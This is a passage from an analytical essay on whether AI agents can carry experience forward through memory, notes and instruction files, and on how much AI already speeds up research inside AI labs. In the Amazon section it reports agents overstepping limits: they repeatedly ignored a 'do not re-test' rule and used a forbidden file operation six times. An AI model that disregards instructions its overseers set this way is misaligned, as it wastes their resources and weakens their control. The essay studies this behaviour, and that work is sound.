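It is unclear how much this reflects the models' judgement, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in their field is a meaningful target, or whether people partly value a question because another person asked it. AI labs have a firmer standard, since they can eventually see whether a programme led to a better model. They may have to wait years, though, and by then the staff, chips and competing methods will have changed.

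A lab can fund only a few large programmes at a time, so it can't use plain search to choose them. Local knowledge probably matters more here than in the other two decisions. Managers need to know how many chips will arrive next year, which team works well together, and what the lab learned from its last big training run. They could give a model most of this in a long memo, except perhaps for their impressions of colleagues. It is unclear whether a model with that memo would choose well, and poor general judgement could easily be a larger obstacle than missing local knowledge.

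A lab could look for an answer in its own history by taking a model whose training ended in 2024, giving it the proposals, budgets and results that managers had at the time, and comparing its choices with theirs. The lab knows how the programmes it funded turned out, but it usually doesn't know what would have happened to the ones it rejected. If the model preferred one of those, the lab may not be able to tell whether the model was wrong or had spotted something the managers missed.

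## Whether written records and memory systems can replace experience

A written record can hold only what its writers can put into words. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that people can pick out a face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Some research skills are like this, such as recognizing when a loss curve is about to go wrong.

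Polanyi also mentioned that the police had partly got around witnesses' difficulty in describing a face by letting them choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. People who can't state a rule can often choose examples, and today's software learns to recognize faces from examples alone.

### Copying a laser and copying an experiment

The best-known evidence that written accounts can fall short comes from physics. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists at British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody had managed it from published articles alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and some failed even with that contact. Advice from a middleman who had never built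 one was not enough.

This was partly because rival laboratories sometimes withheld details, but physicists also left out things they did not know were important. In his later book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins gives the example of the wires connecting the laser's parts. The laser could fail if they were too long, but a builder could use short enough wires by luck and never think to mention their length.

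A machine learning researcher can send a colleague exact copies of the code, settings and data, including any details whose importance nobody has noticed. The Canadians could not do the equivalent, which would have been to send a working laser to everyone who asked.

Software can also record the work as it happens. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which a team of agents shares one record of requests, saved models, measurements and notes. Each agent reads its own and its teammates' entries, decides the next step and submits a job. Separate services then run the job and add the results to the record, so the agent doesn't have to remember to record them.

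Even a complete log of this kind leaves out the conversation in which two people decided to drop an idea, and it rarely records why someone looked closely at one curve and ignored another. Computer clusters also have physical quirks that a copy of the code doesn't reproduce. Still, an agent could learn from files much of what the physicists could learn only from each other, and its main difficulty is more likely to be the amount it has to read.

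### Six months of work in tokens

Suppose that a new employee reads, hears and writes 40,000 words a day for 125 working days, or about six months, and that a token is three quarters of a word. Then

40,000 words × 125 days = 5 million words

5 million words ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.7 million tokens

The largest context windows in common use hold one to two million tokens, so this record would fill between three and seven of them. The estimate of 40,000 words a day is generous, since saying that many aloud at 150 words a minute would take almost four and a half hours. At 10,000 words a day, the record would total about 1.7 million tokens, which would fit in a two-million-token window.

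The estimate counts only words that a person takes in or produces, and computers write far more. A training run that prints a 30-token status line every second produces about 2.6 million tokens a day. No one reads all of that, and an agent wouldn't need to either, because it can search the log for the hour when the loss jumped.

A model may not use text well even if it all fits in the context window. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that models have become good at finding a passage in a very long context when a question requires it. But if a decision depends on five separate passages, and the model has a 96 percent chance of finding each, it will find all five only about 82 percent of the time. At work, there may also be no question to prompt the search. For example, a researcher about to add a benchmark has to remember that there was once trouble with it. A model must also notice when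 a later entry has made an earlier one out of date.

A lab could stay within the limit by keeping only what is useful. If one word in a hundred is worth keeping, six months of work comes to 67,000 tokens, which any current model can hold. The hard part would then be choosing which one percent to keep.

### Four ways to carry experience forward

Most coding agents rely on a long context with summaries. The agent works until its window is nearly full, then writes a summary of the session. The scaffold opens a new window containing the summary, and the agent continues from there. Summaries usually fail by dropping a detail that matters later, as when Claude Code left out the reason for Patel's optimisation. These losses accumulate, so if each summary keeps 90 percent of the useful facts in the previous one, only about 35 percent will be left after ten summaries.

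Some agents can run for weeks with very little written memory. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports that a system for deep learning experiments ran for over 30 days and more than 500 cycles with a memory of about 5,000 characters, less than two pages of text. Even if each of its four projects had its own memory, that is about 40 characters per cycle. The system's results improved by 52 percent across the four projects, but without a comparison to an agent that had no memory, it is hard to know how much the memory helped.

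Searchable notes keep the full record outside the model's context window. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) describes the usual steps. After each attempt at a coding task, the system stores a summary of the problem, the solution and the reasoning, and records whether the attempt succeeded. It converts the summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. When a new task arrives, the system converts its description the same way, finds the closest matches and puts a few of them at the top of the agent's prompt.

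The weakness of this method is that a similar note may not be relevant. In one case from *VibeMemBench* (2026), which tests memory systems on real code repositories, an agent without memory solved a task on every attempt. With memory, it received a record that pointed to a different piece of code, worked there instead and failed every time. *VibeMemBench* analysed 231 cases in which memory made results worse. The agent had received a suitable record and failed to use it properly in only 31 of them. In most of the others, the problem was the records that the memory system supplied.

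An instruction file is a short text that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. Coding projects often keep one in the repository under the name AGENTS.md. When something goes wrong, a person or an agent adds a rule, and every later session starts with that rule in its context, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. But each rule takes up space and attention even when it doesn't apply, a correct rule may become wrong within months, and an agent may read a rule and break it anyway.

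The last method is to update the weights through further training on records of the model's work. The lessons then take up no room in the context, and the model could in principle pick up skills that nobody can describe. The typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

A model with only two weights can show why this happens. Suppose that

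output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and that training has set both weights to 1. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. In the new task, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0, and the right answer is again 2, but the model's output is 1. Training on the new task changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and it stops when w₁ reaches 2. The model now gets the old task wrong, with an output of 3. Setting w₂ to 0 would have made both answers right, but nothing in the new task pushes w₂ in that direction.

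Mixing some old examples into the training would have fixed this. Developers can also penalize changes to weights that matter for older abilities. The model forgets if the penalty is too weak and can't learn anything new if it is too strong, a problem researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Agent-Dice* (2026) reports good results from a way of combining updates in agents that use graphical interfaces and other tools. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a service that would keep updating agents from their own experience. O'Neill's warning about repeated small updates suggests that the problem remains in practice.

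Notes do not entirely avoid the dilemma. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) points out that old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context. An agent may therefore fail to recall a lesson still on disk because newer notes look more like the current task.

### Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL

According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an agent that finds an old note has learned from it only if the benefit also survives delay and distraction, changes when the world changes, and carries over to situations the agent has not seen before. Testing this takes a series of tasks that share something the agent has to discover for itself.

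*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six series of this kind, including work in a codebase, sales forecasting and poker. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading names and inconsistent formats. It may run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database stores prices can answer the next question about prices almost at once. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

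To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25 percent, because it earned 15 of the 60 points it had missed. The results below are averages over the six series.

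| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and searches for notes | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
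| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with automatic summaries | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. Most rows of their results table support this, but Mem0 produced the same gain as the plain history for GPT-5.4, and several of the other differences are within the margin of error. The series were also only tens of questions long, which favours keeping everything in context. An agent with months of history could not do that.

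The best system captured a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned most clearly in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals, where it could combine many observations. It learned almost nothing in poker, in comparing medical studies or in the codebase task, which is the closest of the six to AI research. Memory may add little in a codebase, because an agent that starts afresh can quickly reread the files. The result for medical studies is more worrying, because experts had checked that there was a pattern to learn, but the agents seem to have followed misleading correlations instead.

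A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. The evidence against the belief was already in the record, which is a reason to doubt that more storage would help. Agents in the shadow evaluations similarly stuck to a conclusion they had reached on the first day. Asawa and colleagues compared the systems with one another, not with people, and the models are now several releases old.

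The benefit of memory depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared series in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with series not designed for such reuse. The tasks covered coding, online research and reasoning about language. The paper's own memory system, MemProbe, stored past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filtered out unreliable experiences. Differences between memory designs were much clearer when tasks built on each other. When they didn't, memory often helped little and could make the agent worse.

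When a lab runs ten experiments on the same model, they share code, data and machines, so an agent running the tenth should benefit from remembering the first nine. A project on a new question may share only the cluster and the launch scripts with earlier work, and old conclusions about model design could then distract the agent.

Other results are more favourable to memory. *SCLATE* (2026) reports that all ten models it tested did better over 346 rounds with any of the memory set-ups than with none. But a more elaborate system isn't reliably better than a simple one, since adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes made performance worse in 11 of 50 comparisons.

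### Carrying lessons between machine learning tasks

These benchmarks cover many kinds of work, while *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers only machine learning research. Five agents worked through short series of related tasks, such as forecasting traffic on several road networks, with 30 minutes per task. In one version, each agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks, and in the other it started each task without any of these.

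The agents with experience were much faster at the start. After a quarter of the time, their best solutions led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly ahead, by 7.6 points, while the other four agents ended within a point of their scores without memory.

Most of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for both Sonnet and Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues measured time from the first working solution and subtracted its score, no agent kept an advantage. The agents had saved time on setup but had not become better at improving a solution, which is close to the difference between local knowledge and research judgement.

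In a further test, each agent began every task in a fresh session and could carry over only written cards. Each card contained a claim, the evidence for it, how confident the agent was, and when the advice would fail. Some agents received cards from the same series of tasks and others from an unrelated series. Cards from the same series led to better first solutions for three of the four models, but those models then took longer to find good solutions, and the cards did not reliably improve the final results. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model.

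Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs, and half an hour is very short for a research task. A head start may help a lab much more when each attempt takes a day.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Instruction files are the easiest method to study, because a researcher can delete the file and see what changes. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this with four coding agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They collected 138 real tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from 11 popular projects, for which the only instruction files were model-generated.

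| Type of file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by a model, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. With so few tasks, the true benefit of the developers' files could be zero or more than twice the measured figure. Cost clearly rose, because agents with a file ran more tests and read more code. The later study *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which such files appeared to save time and tokens, so the effect on cost may depend on the agent and how it receives the file.

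The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it didn't. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the right files sooner. An agent can list the directories itself in a few seconds, so an overview adds little, whereas an outsider may have no way to guess that a project uses uv.

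The study probably understates the value of local knowledge. Many of the original requests were vague, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them as precise specifications. This made the tests fair, but it also supplied the kind of information that METR's contractors lacked when they got a one-sentence request. Like Monorepo-Bench, the study also didn't check whether the code followed the project's conventions, though many of the instructions are meant to make it do so.

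### Amazon's twelve-week run

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, gives the fullest account of a memory file in real research. The team used a version of Karpathy's autoresearch loop to improve book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments in two projects over twelve weeks.

In the first project, the agent rewrote the code for a model that places similar books close together, and each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. The model was scored on how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. Engineers had reached 3.79 percent after four weeks of manual work. The agents reached 6.90 percent on their best test date and averaged 6.18 percent over 11 dates. In the second project, an agent adjusted a system that sorts books into nested groups, with trials of 6 to 52 minutes. The agent roughly doubled the score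 for how similar the books in each group were.

Both agents worked from a file called program.md, which held their instructions and the findings so far. In the first project, the file passed automatically from each run to the next over about ten weeks. In the second, a human researcher edited it between runs.

The second project kept several useful design choices from its early runs, such as a deeper network, after testing them again on more data. In the first project, the agent noticed from statistics in its instructions that 83 percent of the books had no position in the model, because there was no record of anyone buying them together with another book. Without being asked, it designed a way to place them using only their text. Chandran and colleagues say that without the statistics, it would have gone on working with the other 17 percent.

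The agents were worse at remembering what had failed. The file for the second project contained the note "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". An epoch is one pass through the training data, and overfitting means learning the noise in that data as well as its patterns. The agent still tried 100 epochs at least six times, each time arguing that the circumstances were different. In the first project, an agent used the same forbidden file operation six times in four trials.

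The agent's excuse is sometimes valid, because a setting that fails with a small dataset may work with a large one. Good researchers sometimes repeat a failed test for this reason. A better note would include the conditions under which the rule applies, such as the dataset and the network, and the changes that would justify another try. But the agent might still find a reason to ignore a more detailed note, as it did with the simple instruction.

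For many errors, a program works better than a note. The scaffold could refuse to start any run with 100 epochs. Amazon's team did something similar in the first project by adding a second model that corrected each training script before it ran. On its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have wasted more than ten hours by running a job meant for eight chips on one. Like the automatic restarts in Meta's Llama run, this software applies a lesson without anyone having to remember it.

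Repeated failures wasted only about five of the first project's 60 or so trials, roughly half as many as technical faults did. The agents lost more by continuing to make small changes to an idea that had stopped producing gains. In the first project, a third model read the history and suggested that the problem was how the agents were representing the data. The score then rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent in three trials. The history already contained the information needed to see this, so what the agent doing the research lacked was the judgement to step back. In the second project, a person had to make the equivalent change.

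The comparison was not controlled, so some of the gain may have come from extra trials rather than the new advice. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and newer models may follow such files more closely. Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering work in all.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a ten-week project at University College Dublin in which one agent designed an image-recognition network through about 100 experiments. Before each run, the agent wrote down its reasons, the change and the budget, and afterwards it added the result. Partway through, the researchers had to tell it to read the whole log at the start of each session, and they introduced a separate document to draw the findings together. They also found that, unlike Amazon's agents, which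 had relied too little on their notes, this one sometimes relied on them too much, carrying decisions from small experiments into larger ones where they might not hold.

### Local knowledge that already transfers

Commands, file locations, hardware requirements and coding conventions transfer well through written records. They are easy to state and rarely need interpretation, and an agent can quickly tell whether they work. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes another system for research on recommendations, which keeps a playbook for each model with the relevant files, tested commands, chip requirements and known dead ends. Experiments became more reliable as the playbooks grew. Information of this kind probably covers much of what METR's maintainers knew and its contractors had to look up.

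Working code and procedures also transfer, as the early lead of the agents in Qin's experiment shows. An agent that has built a forecasting pipeline can adapt it for the next dataset, and a lab can give the same pipeline to an agent that has never seen it.

Knowledge of past failures transfers only partly. Agents don't always act on a failure they have read about, and knowing about it may not be enough to get past it. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), agents retried 181 failed attempts to fix Python bugs under five conditions, which ranged from a plain retry to one with a record of the first attempt. They solved 17 under all five conditions and 63 under none, so for those 80 bugs, what the agent remembered made no difference to whether it found a fix.

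None of the tests gives much evidence that agents can already use written records to learn when an old lesson applies or what a puzzling result means. People at a lab may learn this from years of its results. A model would need either good enough judgement to work it out from the records or training on many such cases. Updating the model's weights is the natural way to try such training, but the main tests here left the weights unchanged. The longest runs in those tests lasted about three months, while Zhou and Mockus found that software developers were still improving after three years.

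## What AI models already do inside AI labs

The use of AI models inside AI labs is the closest thing to a real test of whether a frozen model can do research. Labs can give a model their internal code, documents, chat messages and results, which outside testers rarely have, and their staff can supply whatever the files leave out. But the labs did not design this work as an experiment. They have not published a comparison with skilled newcomers who had the same files, and each company chooses which figures to release.

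### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude works at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher on more than 90 percent of the work, but performs none of it autonomously.

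*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into 542 nested categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

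This kind of grader may be too generous, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random subset of the same tasks. The sample also comes from written traces, so it probably misses some decisions people make in conversation, which are the ones most likely to depend on unwritten knowledge.

Even so, the rise since February is too large to dismiss. No Claude model spent those six months learning the job as an employee would. Better models, better tools and greater willingness to delegate are more likely causes. Staff may also have written more instructions for agents, but the agents would then have received local knowledge as text.

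The gains seem to be largest in engineering. In April, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the company's acceleration as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgement. Human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers apply their team's standards, and METR's maintainers did this much more consistently than its contractors.

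Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building its own successors.) In Todd's projection, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first quarter of them were. If the remaining tasks are the ones that need judgement or unwritten knowledge, automation will slow down.

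### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, gives a better idea of which tasks the company's agents do, because it sorts their output into Epoch's task categories. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

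Counting text understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 also said planning took little of their time. But OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. An hour of agent time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time, so the ratio measures use rather than output. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that it also had many more chips.

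The most informative evidence about local knowledge comes from OpenAI's help desks. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main technical support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions. Staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal infrastructure.

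Questions about internal infrastructure are almost always specific to one lab. A new hire would have gone to those sessions because the answers were hard to find elsewhere. If agents now answer these questions well, the agents must be getting most of the information they need from code, logs and documents, or from training on OpenAI's own material. This evidence is partly anecdotal, and the systems may just have become easier to use. Questions asked in a shared channel leave written answers for others to find, so if researchers ask an agent in private instead, the lab may need another way to keep those answers.

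Agents are less likely to complete longer tasks without help. Their success rate generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcome OpenAI could determine. A researcher who knows that a task depends on unrecorded history may not give it to an agent.

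OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, the researcher still chooses the task and usually supplies much of the local knowledge needed to specify it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Heavy use of agents does not prove that research is moving faster. METR, which usually tests models that are already public, examined whether research had sped up at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study. They held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI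 use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

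Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. As possible explanations, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new pace is about double a pace that was already fast.

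The 80 percent figure is open to dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But a lab also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting growth in this research compute brings AI's share below half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

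software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour of a lab's researchers, and the lab doubles its research compute to match. Progress then doubles. Without the extra compute, it would have been only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, so AI alone accounts for 46 percent of the increase. But the lab may have bought the compute because AI gave it more ideas worth testing, in which case AI also contributed indirectly to the rest.

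Most of the gain comes from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The doubling is therefore evidence about models working with experienced insiders, who can supply local knowledge the models lack.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If learning on the job were about to become a hard limit, it should have appeared as a bottleneck. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could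 speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't tell from them whether researchers had complained that models lacked unwritten knowledge, or how METR weighed such complaints.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its private estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

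METR puts much less trust in staff opinion. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic survey about model use provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An earlier METR trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI wrote most of its production code but that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

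The 12 percent of Google's code changes that needed no such help can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26 percent. Anthropic can count Claude as "leading" a task that a person requested, corrected and approved, while Google might count the same task among the 88 percent that needed help. Google's figure also covers only code changes, which leave out most of the work of planning and interpreting experiments.

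Google DeepMind's tone changed within weeks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the trend may not reflect the most recent gains.

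Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget, and that they choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. The lab has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or how useful their experiments have been. Comparing the gains per GPU hour from experiments chosen by agents with those from experiments chosen by researchers would provide evidence about judgement that usage figures don't.

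### The arithmetic of partial automation

By Amdahl's law, if half of a lab's work becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, so the work as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up | Time then spent on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 times | 1.8 times | 91% |
| Nine tenths | 2 times | 1.8 times | 18% |
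| Nine tenths | 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |

Two labs could both report a speed-up of 1.8 and have very different prospects. In the first row, the speed-up could rise only to 2 even if AI did the same tasks infinitely fast, while in the second row better AI could raise it as far as 10. METR's central figures imply that AI contributes a speed-up of about 1.8, since 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 2 is 0.8. METR's finding that AI mostly assists researchers fits the second row better, as does Anthropic's claim that Claude at least collaborates on over 90 percent of the work. This is only a rough guide, because progress also depends on chips.

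In the last row, the tenth of the work that AI can't speed up takes more than half of the time. If that tenth is decisions that only experienced insiders can make, then on-the-job skill limits how fast the whole lab can work, even though most tasks don't require it.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. The figure can also be used to test Amdahl's law. If researchers once spent half their time coding and always need code and other work in the same proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produce, so an eightfold increase would be impossible.

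Either much of the new code is worth little, or researchers can partly substitute code for other work. For example, a researcher might have an agent build and test twenty variants of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to try. Kwa used a standard economic model in which σ measures how easily people can make this trade. If coding took half of their time before AI and is now s times as fast, and other work is no faster, then

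research gain = (½ s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

code output = s^σ × (research gain)^(1−σ)

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the first formula approaches the square root of s. Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. The table gives the values that would produce eight times as much code.

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research gain per person |
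|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gain hardly changes across the three rows, although they describe very different working days. This stability is the main strength of Kwa's estimate, because nobody knows how easily code can replace other research work.

The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code and, with σ at 1, a gain of about 2.1. Some of the code may also be for tools that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5, but other METR staff disagreed. Nate Rush thought the increase in real code might be closer to 2.5 times, which would make the gain about 1.6.

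These figures describe researchers' labour, not the lab's overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour with no extra compute makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to METR's published estimate, but the formula's exponents are guesses. Under the formula, labour must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times.

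Kwa's analysis somewhat supports the idea that making many attempts can compensate for selecting them less carefully. The simplest form of Amdahl's law assumes that a given amount of code always requires a fixed amount of thought, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's output. But code can't necessarily replace every kind of thought. Running twenty variants may save a researcher from picking one, but someone still has to recognize when all twenty rest on the same mistake.

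### What people still supply

OpenAI counts helping an agent halfway through a task as an intervention, whether the agent was missing a fact or reasoned badly. A researcher might tell the agent that a cluster will close on Friday, which is local knowledge that the lab could have put in a file. Or the researcher might say that three runs are too few, a correction to the agent's judgement that a skilled outsider could also have made.

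Labs already have the transcripts they need to distinguish these explanations. They could take a random sample of interventions and check whether the agent could have found the missing information in its files, and whether an equally skilled newcomer with those files would have needed the same help. Patel's original view would gain support if many of the missing facts had never been written down, especially if staff struggled to explain them even when asked. If most were already in the files, the remedy would be better search or better use of context.

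The sample should include tasks that staff chose not to delegate, with their reasons. Whoever collects it should also record whether the lab had trained the model on its internal code and documents. If the model already has local knowledge in its weights, its performance would show little about how much of that knowledge fits in a context window.
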